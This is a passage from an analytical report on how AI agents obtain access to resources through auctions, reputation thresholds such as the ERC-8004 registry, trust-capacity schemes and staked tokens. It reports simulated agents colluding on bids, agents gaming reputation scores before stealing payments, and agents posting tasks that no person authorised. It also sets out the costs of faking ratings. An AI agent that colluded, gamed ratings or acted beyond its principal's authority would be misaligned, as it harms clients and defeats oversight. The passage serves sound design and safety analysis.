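The procedure is a contract net with a review stage. A call states a topic, a budget and a time horizon. Each investigator in the invited labs either submits a proposal or writes down why the work isn't worth doing. Three AI judges then score each proposal independently, one for method, one for value and one for boldness. They score independently partly to guard against the first-proposal habit that Bansal and colleagues found. The best proposals receive credit for computing time within the call's budget, and unspent credit returns to a common pool.

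Labs filed about 150 proposals over several calls, and a few dozen became projects. The main line of research was training a large language model by growing it from a smaller one. One lab reported that this reached the same quality with about 30% less computation. Not all the other labs that tested this claim have agreed, and no outside researchers have reviewed the papers. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with a central planner given the same computing budget, so they cannot say whether competition produced the result.

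A human "mayor" governs Research City. The mayor writes the calls, chooses which labs to invite, sets the judges' instructions and controls the size of the pool, but does not tell any investigator what to work on. Once a call was open, no person had to act until the first project reports arrived. The mayor still has fairly strong control, because the agents can spend only what the mayor has put in the pool.

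An agent's grant set how much computing time it could use but did not limit what it could see on the computing infrastructure that all the labs shared. In one project, an agent listed the jobs running there, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. An invoice agent with a carefully limited payment mandate could have the same problem if the accounting system let every agent read every client's ledger.

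### What the bids leave out

The experiments mostly concern agents that want the fee or the task. When an award also brings access, a bidder may want the access more. Suppose the invoice job costs an agent $35, and the agent's operator could sell the firm's supplier prices to a competitor for $60. The agent could bid $0 and its operator would still come out $25 ahead. The lowest-price rule therefore favours the bidders with the most to gain from misusing the ledger. Adding expected harm to the price helps only if the firm can detect an intention to misuse the ledger, which the bidder will not report. A very low bid is some evidence of that intention, but new companies also bid below cost to win customers.

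Wealth gives bidders another advantage. A rich operator can bid below cost for months, or put up a deposit that a small one cannot afford. The equal budgets in *Virtual Agent Economies* address this for shared resources, but they would not stay equal if users could freely buy more of the currency with dollars. Tomašev and colleagues want that exchange regulated. In *Diagon*, wealth was more evenly spread when agents traded than when they were self-reliant. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 at perfect equality, was 0.33 with trade and 0.42 without it. But all the agents started with the same amount of money, so the experiment does not show what happens when some start rich.

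Bidders can also collude. If A, B and C agree on their bids, they can raise the price and choose which of them gets access to the ledger. Asaria and colleagues cite simulated markets in which severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. Enforced rules reduced this to 5.6%, while instructing the agents not to collude made no reliable difference. They also cite pricing agents that kept prices above the competitive level even though they could communicate only through prices. Blocking messages between bidders is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent collusion, and agents built on the same model may bid alike without any agreement.

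Some harms fall on people outside the auction. Suppose C sends the scanned invoices to an outside service, with a 1% chance of a leak that would cost the firm's suppliers a total of $5,000. That adds $50 to C's expected harm and raises its total from $74 to $124, which makes B the better choice. But C has no reason to mention the risk, and the firm may have no reason to ask, since its suppliers would bear the loss. The auction could include such costs only if a law or the market's operator required someone to count them. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the related issue of dividing burdens as well as goods, including agents' carbon footprint and the local effects of their actions.

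Finally, the winner may hire another agent to do the work. C could win at $70, hire A for $40 and keep $30. The firm would then pay C's price and bear A's 5% risk, for a total of $170, which is worse than any of the original bids. *Diagon* includes a mild version of this incentive. Each winning agent passes the work to a temporary worker and pays for the worker's computing, so choosing a cheaper model raises the winner's profit. Tying the credential to C's key would stop A from using it directly, but C could still send A the invoices and submit whatever payments A recommended.

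### Who posted the goal

The firm's owner has less control when she auctions the job than when she picks an agent by name. But she still delegates the job by posting it, so she remains the principal.

A platform between the user and the agents makes it less clear what the user has authorised. *Agentic Enterprise* (Narechania, Endert and Sinha, 2025) proposes markets of specialised agents for companies. It assumes that a "planner" runs the platform, is accountable to its users, and manages the agents to maximise its own utility. It also assumes that agents advertise their abilities "whether truthful or not". If an employee asks such a platform for a sales forecast, the planner may split this goal into several tasks and choose the winning agents according to what pays the platform best. The employee remains the principal for the forecast, but it is less certain that she has authorised each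 task the planner created, particularly if one requires access to customer records that she never mentioned.

The same difficulty grows when agents post tasks themselves. If the invoice agent hires another agent to read scanned documents, the new task still serves the owner's purpose, and a record linking the two postings would let the bank trace it back to her. Ordinary computer systems do not keep such a record by default. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that the process, the basic unit operating systems use to run programs and protect resources, does not include authority tied to a goal. The system can check whether a program may open a file without any information about what the file is needed for. Foster also notes that grid computing, which let research institutions share computers, already had ways to delegate credentials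 and negotiate access across organisations, but its participants followed policies people had written in advance. An agent that invents a new task may need access that no existing policy covers.

Research City has already moved partly in this direction. The mayor opened one call that named no topic, and the labs chose their own questions. The mayor still approved the budget, so a person authorised the spending without choosing the goal. Asaria and colleagues note that agents could in principle also write the calls, invitations and judges' instructions, since these are only text, which would leave the size of the pool as the only control they could not change.

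An agent with its own money might not need even that approval. It could use some of the $5,000 it had earned from other jobs to post a task of its own, such as collecting the bank details of a hundred small suppliers. Its owner could still shut it down, but might not know that the task exists. The winning agent could show a valid award and a paid fee. If a supplier's bank investigated the request, it could trace the records back to the agent that posted the task, but would find no person who had asked for the work.

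## Reputation thresholds as a source of access

The invoice firm needed to know how likely each bidder was to cause a loss to run a sensible auction, and the bidders had reason to understate that risk. Their past clients may be a better source of this information. If enough clients publish ratings, an accounting service could skip the auction and admit any agent with a score above 90 out of 100.

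Under a reputation threshold, an agent's access depends on feedback from its clients. A client hires an agent and rates its work, and a registry stores the rating under the agent's identity. When the agent later asks a service for access, the service combines the agent's ratings into a score, usually an average, and compares the score with the threshold. Software then issues or refuses an access credential.

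Ratings are supposed to influence behaviour as well as predict it. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) gives the example of Uber, where a driver whose rating falls below a threshold can permanently lose access to the platform. That risk gives drivers a reason to behave well even with passengers they will never meet again.

### From a score to a spending limit

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in February 2026, proposes "graduated authority" rather than a single cut-off. Agents with low trust face strict constraints, such as caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. For example, an accounting service might let an agent with a score below 70 prepare payments for a bookkeeper to confirm. An agent between 70 and 90 might pay up to $50 on its own, and one above 90 might pay up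 to $500.

Under the proposal, an agent's score could give it standing permissions only for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. Bank transfers are hard to reverse, so even an agent with a score of 97 should arguably need approval to pay a large invoice. If an agent's score dropped suddenly, the system would automatically cancel its active credentials, including any it had passed on to other agents.

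A single average score may be the wrong measure of reputation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also describes a portfolio of signed credentials, in which other agents or certifying bodies vouch for particular skills, and scores for how an agent works, such as how clearly it explains itself. A portfolio would suit the invoice firm better than an average, because skill at translating contracts is weak evidence that an agent will notice a duplicate invoice.

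### How ERC-8004 records feedback

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. Its contracts went live there on January 29, 2026. The most detailed evidence on how they work in practice comes from Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, who describe three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token. The token points to a registration file, in which the owner describes the agent and lists its services.
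- The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the main networks during their study.

A feedback record has six parts:

$$f = (a, c, v, d, t_1, t_2)$$

Here $a$ is the agent, $c$ is the client's blockchain address, $v$ is a whole number, $d$ is a number of decimal places, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are tags that name what the client is rating. The normalised value of the record is

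$$\tilde{v} = \frac{v}{10^{d}}$$

so a client that wants to give 87.5 submits $v = 875$ and $d = 1$. An agent's score is the mean of these values:

$$S(a) = \frac{\tilde{v}_1 + \tilde{v}_2 + \cdots + \tilde{v}_n}{n}$$

Whoever requests the average chooses which clients and tags to include, and the average covers the $n$ matching records that clients have not revoked. The registry has no official score, so two services that choose differently can get different scores for the same agent on the same day.

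The contract rejects feedback from an agent's owner or authorised operators. Anyone else can rate the agent, even if they have never hired it. A client can attach proof of payment in a separate file, but the contract neither requires nor checks it.

### What the registries contained

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation event on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from launch until May 13, 2026. They flagged many reviewers as likely participants in Sybil attacks, in which somebody creates many false identities to gain influence or fabricate a reputation.

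| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
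| Median fee for one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered identities do not seem to be working agents. On Ethereum, 53% have no link to a registration file. The study's count of services, described as "live" in the abstract, covers those that owners declared in their files, so the share that would answer a request could be lower.

The ratings are also hard to compare. Clients use the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollar amounts. On Base, 730 records contain an agent's revenue, with values up to about 5,000. An accounting service that averaged all the values would admit an agent with $1,600 in revenue and reject one with five out of five stars. Counting only ratings with the same tag does not fully solve this, because some clients on Ethereum who used the tag "review" rated out of 5 and others out of 100.

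An agent can have very different reputation scores on different blockchains. Among 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, but their Base scores ranged from 40 to 100. Many would therefore meet a threshold of 90 on BSC but not on Base.

Few records contain evidence that the client used the agent. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain has neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone a payment of the kind that agents commonly use.

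### The price of a false reputation

Suppose an agent has three honest ratings that average 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the accounting service admits agents at 90. The agent's owner decides to make up the difference with false ratings of 100. Xiong and colleagues give the number of false ratings required as

$$k = \left\lceil n \, \frac{\tau - m}{v_{\max} - \tau} \right\rceil = \left\lceil 3 \times \frac{90 - 80}{100 - 90} \right\rceil = 3$$

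where $n$ is the number of existing ratings, $m$ is their mean, $\tau$ is the threshold and $v_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating. The honest ratings add up to 240 and the false ones to 300, and 540 divided by six is 90. If the service required a score above 90, the owner would need a fourth.

At median fees, three false ratings cost about 17 cents on Ethereum, 1.3 cents on BSC and 0.8 cents on Base. An agent's owner can't submit them from the wallet that controls the agent, but needs only one other wallet, because a client can rate the same agent repeatedly. One client on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

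This calculation assumes that somebody caps ratings at 100. The contract itself accepts values up to $10^{38}$, so a single false rating of 120 would also bring the agent to 90. The same weakness lets an attacker destroy a good score. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

With a cap in place, a long honest record makes an attack only slightly more expensive. An agent with 1,000 ratings averaging 80 would need 1,000 false ratings of 100 to reach 90 and gain permission to make $500 payments. Those ratings would cost $2.70 on Base. Most agents have few ratings, though. Among tags that appear to use a 100-point scale, the median agent needed only one more perfect rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer.

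Using the median instead of the mean would stop one extreme rating from deciding the score, but it would not help much in the example. If the honest ratings were 75, 80 and 85, three false ratings of 100 would raise the median from 80 to 92.5. An attacker has to supply about half of the ratings to control a median, which takes only a few false ratings when an agent has three honest ones.

Automatic revocation makes false low ratings more dangerous. If an honest agent has three ratings of 95, a competitor can submit a zero, which lowers the agent's average to about 71 and cuts off any access that requires a higher score. Submitting that rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists a similar attack, reputation sabotage, in which a client gives an agent a real task and then falsely reports a failure, but on ERC-8004 the attacker can submit the rating without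 giving the agent a task.

### How the study identified Sybil attacks

Xiong and colleagues inferred coordination among reviewers from how their wallets were funded. A new wallet needs a little currency to pay fees, so somebody has to fund it. They traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on back to a root. They flagged reviewers who shared a root, even on different blockchains. For this flag, they ignored smart contracts that fund wallets, treating them as shared infrastructure.

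Shared funding is circumstantial evidence of coordination. Two strangers might withdraw their first funds from the same cryptocurrency exchange, and if the exchange pays from an ordinary account, ignoring smart contracts will not prevent their wallets from being linked. A company might also fund wallets for employees who rate agents honestly. The study gives no error rate for the flag, so its percentages are better read as estimates of coordination than as rates of proven fraud.

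The method can also miss attackers. Someone who funds each wallet from a different exchange account may leave no common root. Funding wallets through a smart contract also avoids the flag. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. Xiong and colleagues found this group only by tracing the operator behind the contract and comparing the wallets' activity.

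The largest flagged groups do look automated. On BSC, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, nearly three-quarters of all the feedback on that chain. About 73% of those records gave a score of 70. Independent clients would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, but 70 is an odd score to choose for someone trying to get agents past a threshold.

The flagged feedback affected scores differently on each chain. Where an agent also had other feedback, the flagged records typically raised its score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 on BSC and barely changed it on Base. Some of these reviewers may have been filling the registry automatically without trying to promote anyone.

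For a service that relies on a threshold, the flagged reviewers' motives matter less than what feedback remains once their ratings are removed. On Base, 86.8% of rated agents would have no feedback. On Ethereum the figure is only 15.8%, but the problem there is worse among the agents that a client might hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents with a declared service, and where other feedback remained, they had typically inflated the score by 15.9 points. The study does not establish whether anyone lost money by trusting these scores.

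### Filtering the reviewers

Under ERC-8004, the raw average of an agent's ratings is not meant to show whether the agent is trustworthy. The specification warns about Sybil attacks, and its standard averaging function requires the caller to list the reviewers to count. If an accounting service listed only its own long-standing clients, ten thousand false wallets would have no effect. But most agents would have no ratings from those clients, and someone would have to maintain the list. The specification describes an expected layer of services that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that this layer does not yet exist.

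They recommend changes to the standard itself, including a fixed scale for each tag, limits on the influence of each reviewer and each funder, and a higher cost for more influential feedback, such as a deposit that the reviewer can lose in a dispute. They would also require every rating to refer to a real payment or task.

That last requirement would have to include verification. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the records that declared a payment, the same share as for records with no evidence, because anyone can type a payment reference into the file. Even if payments were verified, the agent's owner could pay the agent from another wallet, get the money back, and lose only the transaction fees.

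### AgentValve's limit on total losses

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) replaces the universal score with limited amounts of trust between particular agents. Its protocol decides whether one agent may pay another. If agent A trusts agent C with 10 units of money, the network contains a link from A to C with a capacity of 10. A can pay a stranger 10 units only if it can find one or more paths of such links to the stranger with enough spare capacity. The money goes directly to the stranger, and the path shows that a chain of agents vouches for that amount.

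Suppose an attacker controls several identities, and the only links from honest agents to any of them are two links with a capacity of 10 each. Every path from an honest agent to the attacker has to cross one of those two links. The honest agents can therefore have at most 20 units at risk at any one time. The attacker can create 10,000 more identities and have them trust one another with 1,000 units each, but this adds nothing to the two links that lead in from outside. Zhang and colleagues write the general rule as

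$$F_{\mathbb{H}}(t) \leq C_t(\mathbb{H}, \mathbb{A})$$

where $F_{\mathbb{H}}(t)$ is the most that the honest agents $\mathbb{H}$ can lose at time $t$, and $C_t(\mathbb{H}, \mathbb{A})$ is the total capacity of the links from them to the attacker's agents $\mathbb{A}$. Paying its own identities in a circle does not help the attacker either, because those payments never cross the boundary.

A smart contract reserves capacity along the path when it admits a payment, so two simultaneous payments cannot use the same trust. If the buyer then gives positive feedback, the capacity becomes available again and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount of the payment. Neutral feedback only releases the capacity, and negative feedback destroys it. If the buyer gives no feedback before a deadline, anyone can have the contract treat the missing feedback as neutral.

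Buyers can abuse this system as well. An attacker could buy from honest agents through long paths and then give negative feedback to destroy the trust along those paths. AgentValve limits the damage by making the attacker pay honest agents before it gains any links into their part of the network, and by capping the length of each path. If a path can have at most six links, an attacker that has paid honest agents $10 can destroy at most $50 of the trust between them. The attacker may lose less than $10 overall, since it might receive useful services or a refund.

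### Tests and costs

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on artificial networks and on a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links derived from Ethereum transactions between January 29 and August 2, 2026. As they increased the number of false identities from 1 to 10,000, the possible loss stayed at the capacity of the boundary. Under two simpler rules, one that counted positive ratings and one that added up reported payments, it grew in proportion to the number of identities. These rules had no defence against Sybil attacks, so the comparison mostly confirms that the software implements the mathematics correctly.

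Admitting a payment between agents that already have a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, depending on the fee level, and uses roughly three times as much computation as an ordinary token transfer. That fee is affordable for a $312 invoice but not for a job worth a few cents.

The larger drawback is that the system refuses honest payments. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments of up to about $12 each on the Ethereum network. For 44 of them, the network did not contain enough trust on any combination of paths. The system admitted 13 payments with very short paths and 50 with the most generous settings. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents with more and larger links, generous settings admitted nearly every payment. AgentValve might therefore work well in a mature market, but a new market would have to refuse about half of these payments.

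### Who the network trusts first

A new seller has no incoming links, so nobody can pay it. AgentValve solves this with "TrustRoots", starting agents that the protocol assumes to be honest. The seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives the same amount of capacity from a TrustRoot, within a budget set in advance. An attacker can do this too, but each dollar of starting capacity costs it a dollar, and splitting the fee among a hundred identities gains it nothing.

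Reputation systems seem to need some trusted starting point. Hu and colleagues cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful reputation formula can be both Sybil-proof and symmetric (roughly, treating all identities alike). AgentValve avoids this limit by treating a few agents differently. Somebody has to choose those agents, and the guarantee on losses depends on choosing the right ones. This choice is a decision about admission, so it doesn't make anyone the principal of the agents that join later.

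The guarantee also limits only how much an attacker can take at one time. Suppose the attacker takes 20 units and the buyers do not notice the fraud before the feedback deadline. The contract then restores the capacity, and the attacker can take another 20. After five rounds, the attacker has taken 100 units from honest agents without ever exceeding the limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest different deadlines for different services, but a longer deadline also ties up honest agents' capacity for longer.

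The idea would be harder to apply to other kinds of access. A payment has an amount that the contract can compare with a capacity, but permission to read a ledger does not. The accounting service could decide that reading a ledger puts $2,000 at risk and require that much trust. The guarantee would then be only as reliable as the service's estimate of the cost of a leak.

### Problems that honest ratings leave

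Even if every rating were honest, a strict threshold would exclude new agents, because they can't earn ratings until somebody gives them work. Graduated authority lets them start with small tasks under close supervision, while AgentValve charges them a fee instead.

However new agents get access, the terms have to be fairly unattractive, or agents with bad records will use them to start again. Suppose the accounting service lets unrated agents pay up to $50 but bars agents with scores below 70. An agent that steals from a client and falls to 40 can register under a new identity and regain its $50 limit. To prevent this, the service would have to treat every newcomer, including honest ones, about as badly as a known offender, because it can't tell honest newcomers from dishonest agents that have returned. Hu and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Friedman and Resnick that supports this: when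 identities are easy to replace, no stable arrangement does better than one that puts newcomers at some initial disadvantage.

An owner can also sell an identity with good ratings. An ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, and feedback is linked to the agent's number, which stays the same when the token changes hands. The registry clears the agent's payment address on transfer but keeps the ratings. Many transfers are probably innocent. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. Xiong and colleagues' figures do not show how often people buy an identity for its score. A service could ignore ratings from before a transfer, but an owner can get around this by selling the wallet's private key, which leaves no transfer on the blockchain.

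An agent can change without being sold. Hu and colleagues describe an agent as a combination of parts, such as a model, instructions, memory and tool-use rules, any of which its operator can replace. Suppose an invoice agent has 400 ratings averaging 97, and its vendor switches to a cheaper model whose work earns ratings of 60. The agent's score will stay at or above 90 until 94 more clients have rated it.

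Counting only recent ratings would reveal the change sooner but also make the score easier to fake, because fewer honest ratings would offset the false ones. Starting a new record for each version would be more accurate, but a vendor that updated its agent every month would always be a newcomer.

An agent can behave well on small tasks until it gets access to something worth stealing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that agents can inflate their scores by accepting only simple, low-risk work. For example, an agent could do 100 small jobs with an average score of 98, then start diverting one $500 payment from each new client. Even if every victim immediately gave it a zero, its score would stay above a threshold of 90 until the ninth theft, when it would have stolen $4,500.

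Separate scores for different kinds of work would help here, as would giving more weight to ratings of large jobs. In AgentValve, trust from satisfied buyers grows only by the amounts they have paid, so a hundred $5 jobs would add $500 of capacity. The agent could still take that $500, but only after doing about $500 worth of business.

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is the wrong tool for governing agents built on language models, because a bad rating does not hurt such an agent as it would hurt a person, and the agent may not remember it. They prefer rules that constrain agents before they act. Their conclusion about reputation seems too strong where an identifiable company runs the agent, because the company loses business when its ratings fall. Clients already rely on the reputations of firms whose staff and methods change. But the accounting service would then be judging the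 company, so it would need to know which company it was dealing with. ERC-8004 requires only a blockchain address for the owner, and a company with a bad record can get a new address in seconds.

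## Tokens and smart contracts as a source of access

If an accounting service can't judge an agent's record or find out which company runs it, the service could use a token rule, which would open its clients' ledgers to any agent with the right token.

How much protection this gives depends on what "token" means. A capability token is an unforgeable credential that carries a specific permission, such as reading one ledger until Friday. A stake is a deposit that an agent puts up and can lose for misconduct, a penalty known as slashing. A transferable holding is a balance of coins or voting shares that anyone can buy, and some projects give access or votes to anyone who holds enough.

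| | Capability token | Stake | Transferable holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues or supplies it | Whoever grants the access | The agent or its operator | The project that created it, then any seller |
| Can the agent sell it? | No, if it works only with that agent's key | Not while the contract holds it | Yes |
| Does a person stand behind it? | Yes, if the first signature is a person's | Somebody supplied the money, but perhaps anonymously | Not necessarily |

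### How a contract checks a balance

Suppose the accounting service creates a membership token and offers access to any agent that holds at least 1,000 of them. A smart contract could run the check as follows:

1. The agent sends the contract a request signed with its private key. The blockchain's computers verify the signature, which establishes the address that sent the request.
2. The contract looks up that address in the membership token's own records and finds a balance of 1,200.
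3. It compares 1,200 with the required 1,000. If the balance were too low, it would reject the request.
4. It records that this address may read the ledger for the next 24 hours.
5. The ledger is on the service's own server, so the server looks up the contract's record. It then asks the agent to sign a random string, to prove that it controls the address, and opens the ledger.

The service can refuse at the last step because it runs the server. If the resource were money held in the contract, the contract would pay it out, and nobody could stop the payment.

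Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of how agents and blockchains interact, express such a rule as a function:

$$\mathcal{P}(a, t, s) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

Here $a$ is the agent, $t$ is the transaction it requests, and $s$ is the current state of the blockchain, including balances, spending limits and expiry times. Their model defines an agent by its identifier, keys, declared capabilities, level of autonomy and a reference to its AI model. This definition has no field for a principal, so a contract could apply the rule correctly to an agent that acts for nobody.

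The check also shows only that the agent had the tokens at one moment. After passing it, the agent could send its 1,200 tokens to a second agent, which could pass the same check and send them to a third. Ten agents could all gain access with the same tokens. The service could prevent this by locking the tokens while an agent has access, or by checking the balance again at every request.

### Capability tokens and the chain back to a user

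A capability token grants specific permissions regardless of the holder's balance. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a September proposal from Accenture Labs, uses a trip from Los Angeles to Paris as an example. The traveller signs a token that gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a $5,000 budget and permission to delegate. Atlas issues a narrower token to a flight agent, Skyway, which can search for flights and hold seats worth up to $1,500 but can't pay for them. Other agents get similar tokens for hotels, restaurants and local transport.

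When the agents have a plan, Atlas asks the traveller to approve it. Atlas then cancels the tokens for holding reservations and issues new ones that permit payment, with more exact amounts. When Skyway presents its token, the booking service checks that every signature in the chain is valid, that each grant is narrower than the one before, and that no grant has been revoked. It can also ask Skyway to prove that it holds the private key the token is bound to. If the traveller revokes Atlas's token, any service that checks the chain will refuse all the agents below Atlas.

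Checking that each grant is narrower can require knowledge of the subject. A program can easily compare $1,500 with $5,000, but deciding whether "a seat to Orly" falls within "a flight to Paris" requires knowing that Orly is a Paris airport. Comparing each grant with its parent also does not limit total spending. If Atlas gave Skyway $1,500 and the hotel agent $4,000, each budget would be within the $5,000 limit, but together they would exceed it by $500. Somebody would have to keep a running total that the airline and the hotel could both consult.

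The chain leads back to a person only because the bank requires it to start with a registered customer's key. Subramanian and Sengupta define an agent as a program that acts only on behalf of a human, directly or through other agents, and they expect a bank to have registered its customer's public key in advance. If a bank also accepted chains that started with an agent's own key, the signatures would be just as valid and every later grant could still be narrower, but the chain would not ensure that a person had authorised the payment.

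### AgentBound Tokens

Some proposals combine credentials with deposits. *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?* (Chaffer, January 2025) proposes AgentBound Tokens, each of which belongs permanently to one agent. The tokens record a changing score for the agent's compliance, accuracy and effect on society. They also serve as collateral. An agent stakes some of its tokens to use a resource, and the amount required depends on how reliable the agent has been. An agent that breaks the rules automatically loses tokens.

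For example, the accounting service might require a new agent to stake 100 AgentBound Tokens to read a ledger, and a proven one to stake only 20. If either agent then copied supplier prices without permission, a smart contract would cancel some or all of its stake. Groups of people and AI systems would settle disputes, and could lose their own tokens if they judged corruptly. A panel of human validators could review large, contested losses.

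Chaffer would also let an agent lease its tokens to another agent while remaining liable for that agent's behavior. If the invoice agent leased tokens to an agent that reads scanned documents, and that agent leaked data, the invoice agent would lose its tokens. It would therefore have a reason to choose its subcontractor carefully, unlike the auction winner, which could hire a cheaper agent and leave the firm with the extra risk.

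Other designs make agents' identities transferable. In *Intelligent System of Emergent Knowledge* (2025), a proposed network for coordinating agents, a tradable token contains an agent's skills, work history and reputation scores. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable. Making a token non-transferable prevents its sale, but its holder can still sell the private key to the account that holds it.

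A token that nobody can sell is an awkward deposit, because losing it costs the agent no money directly. The agent loses only the access and future work the token would have brought. If a new agent can get 100 tokens for free, its operator can misuse a ledger, lose the tokens and start again with another agent. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (2025) proposes accepting either AgentBound Tokens or governance tokens, which carry votes, as a security deposit. Slashing would cost the operator more if the deposit were governance tokens with a market price.

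Chaffer calls the framework "purely theoretical", so there is no evidence yet of how agents would respond to it. Its name can also mislead, because a token bound to an agent does not tie that agent to a principal. Unless a registry records who owns the agent, an investigator who identifies the token still won't know whom to contact.

### How large a deposit must be

For a deposit to deter misuse, the expected loss must be at least as large as the gain:

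$$pS \geq g$$

Here $p$ is the probability that somebody detects the misuse and the contract takes the deposit, $S$ is the size of the deposit, and $g$ is what the agent or its operator would gain from the misuse. With a 30% chance of detection, a $1,000 deposit deters misuse that would gain up to $300. To deter misuse that would gain $5,000, the deposit must be about $16,700.

This assumes that the agent keeps the gain even when somebody catches it. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, a proposal for penalising contradictory claims in supply chains, also considers the case in which detection reverses the gain. The expected profit from misuse is then $(1-p)g - pS$, and the deposit must satisfy

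$$S \geq \frac{1-p}{p}\,g$$

The table shows the deposit needed to deter a $5,000 gain under each assumption.

| Chance of detection | If the agent keeps the gain | If detection reverses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $5,556 | $556 |
| 30% | $16,667 | $11,667 |
| 5% | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| 1% | $500,000 | $495,000 |

Cochinescu recommends the first assumption as the cautious one. It also suits the invoice firm, because nobody can make a competitor forget the supplier prices it has bought.

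The probability of detection is the hardest number to estimate. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose an economy of agents on a blockchain with a minimum stake based on a similar inequality. They recognise that this probability differs between attacks and can be close to zero, and that a colluding majority could escape detection. Partly for this reason, as well as requiring deposits, the design links every agent to a human owner, who bears the sanctions when the agent misbehaves.

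More observers can raise the probability of detection. If three people independently check the agent's work, and each has a 30% chance of noticing the misuse, at least one will notice it about 66% of the time. The deposit needed to deter misuse that gains $5,000 would fall from $16,700 to about $7,600. But three copies of the same monitoring program would miss the same things. Cochinescu also warns that people may not do enough monitoring, because checking is costly and only the first person to report a contradiction receives a reward.

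An agent may also have future income to lose. If getting caught would cost it $6,000 in later profits, the deposit could fall by $6,000, to about $10,700. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this combination of reputation and stakes. The reduction is smaller if the agent can cheaply start again under a new identity. The paper also finds that larger stakes make honest work more expensive and can reduce the agent's effort.

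That cost could determine whether the invoice job is worth taking. At an interest rate of 6% a year, locking up $16,700 for a month costs about $84, more than any of the three agents in the earlier auction wanted for the whole job. The agent could spread this cost by using one deposit for ten clients, but it could then cheat all ten at once. If it could gain $5,000 from each, the deposit would have to deter a gain of $50,000.

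### Where the forfeited money goes

Slashing punishes the agent but does not necessarily compensate the victim. In *BE-CTDE* (2026), a design for training groups of agents together, each agent puts up a stake and loses it if the system flags its behaviour. The system shares part of the forfeited money among the agents it did not flag and destroys the rest. For example, if one of ten agents lost a $1,000 stake and the system shared 60% of it, the other nine would each receive about $67 and the system would destroy the remaining $400. Cochinescu suggests dividing the money among the person who proves the misconduct, other people who reported it, and the system's treasury.

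One reason to destroy some of a forfeited deposit is that an operator could otherwise recover the money by reporting its own agent. Suppose a dishonest agent with a $16,700 deposit takes $5,000 from a client, and its operator then reports it from another wallet. If the reporter receives 80% of the deposit, the operator gets back $13,360 and loses only $3,340, which is less than the agent stole. Giving the money to victims has a similar weakness if the operator can pose as one of them.

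A victim might not recover much even if the whole deposit went to compensation. The deposit needed to deter an agent depends on the agent's gain, which can be much smaller than the victim's loss. Suppose an agent could sell supplier prices for $60, but the leak would cost the suppliers $5,000. With a 30% chance of detection, a $200 deposit is enough to deter the agent, but it would cover only 4% of the loss if the agent leaked the prices anyway. A service that wants to protect its clients would therefore also need insurance or a compensation fund.

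### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

The deterrence calculation fails when one person gains and another loses the deposit. A single private key controls an ordinary Ethereum account, and a contract treats anyone who signs with that key as the account's owner. If a thief steals the invoice agent's key and takes $5,000, the honest operator loses the deposit. Raising the deposit to $1 million would increase the operator's loss without deterring the thief. Cochinescu makes the same point about signed claims, since a thief with an honest company's key can sign contradictory claims and have the contract slash the company.

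Binding a credential to its holder's key, as AP2 does, protects it only from a thief who lacks the key. Otsuka and colleagues describe DPoP, a general standard for such binding, which matters more for agents than for people because agents' tokens often last longer and pass through more outside tools and other agents. Subramanian and Sengupta protect the user's keys by keeping them in a wallet that runs separately from the language model. The agent can have the wallet present a credential to a service, but the key never enters the text that the model processes.

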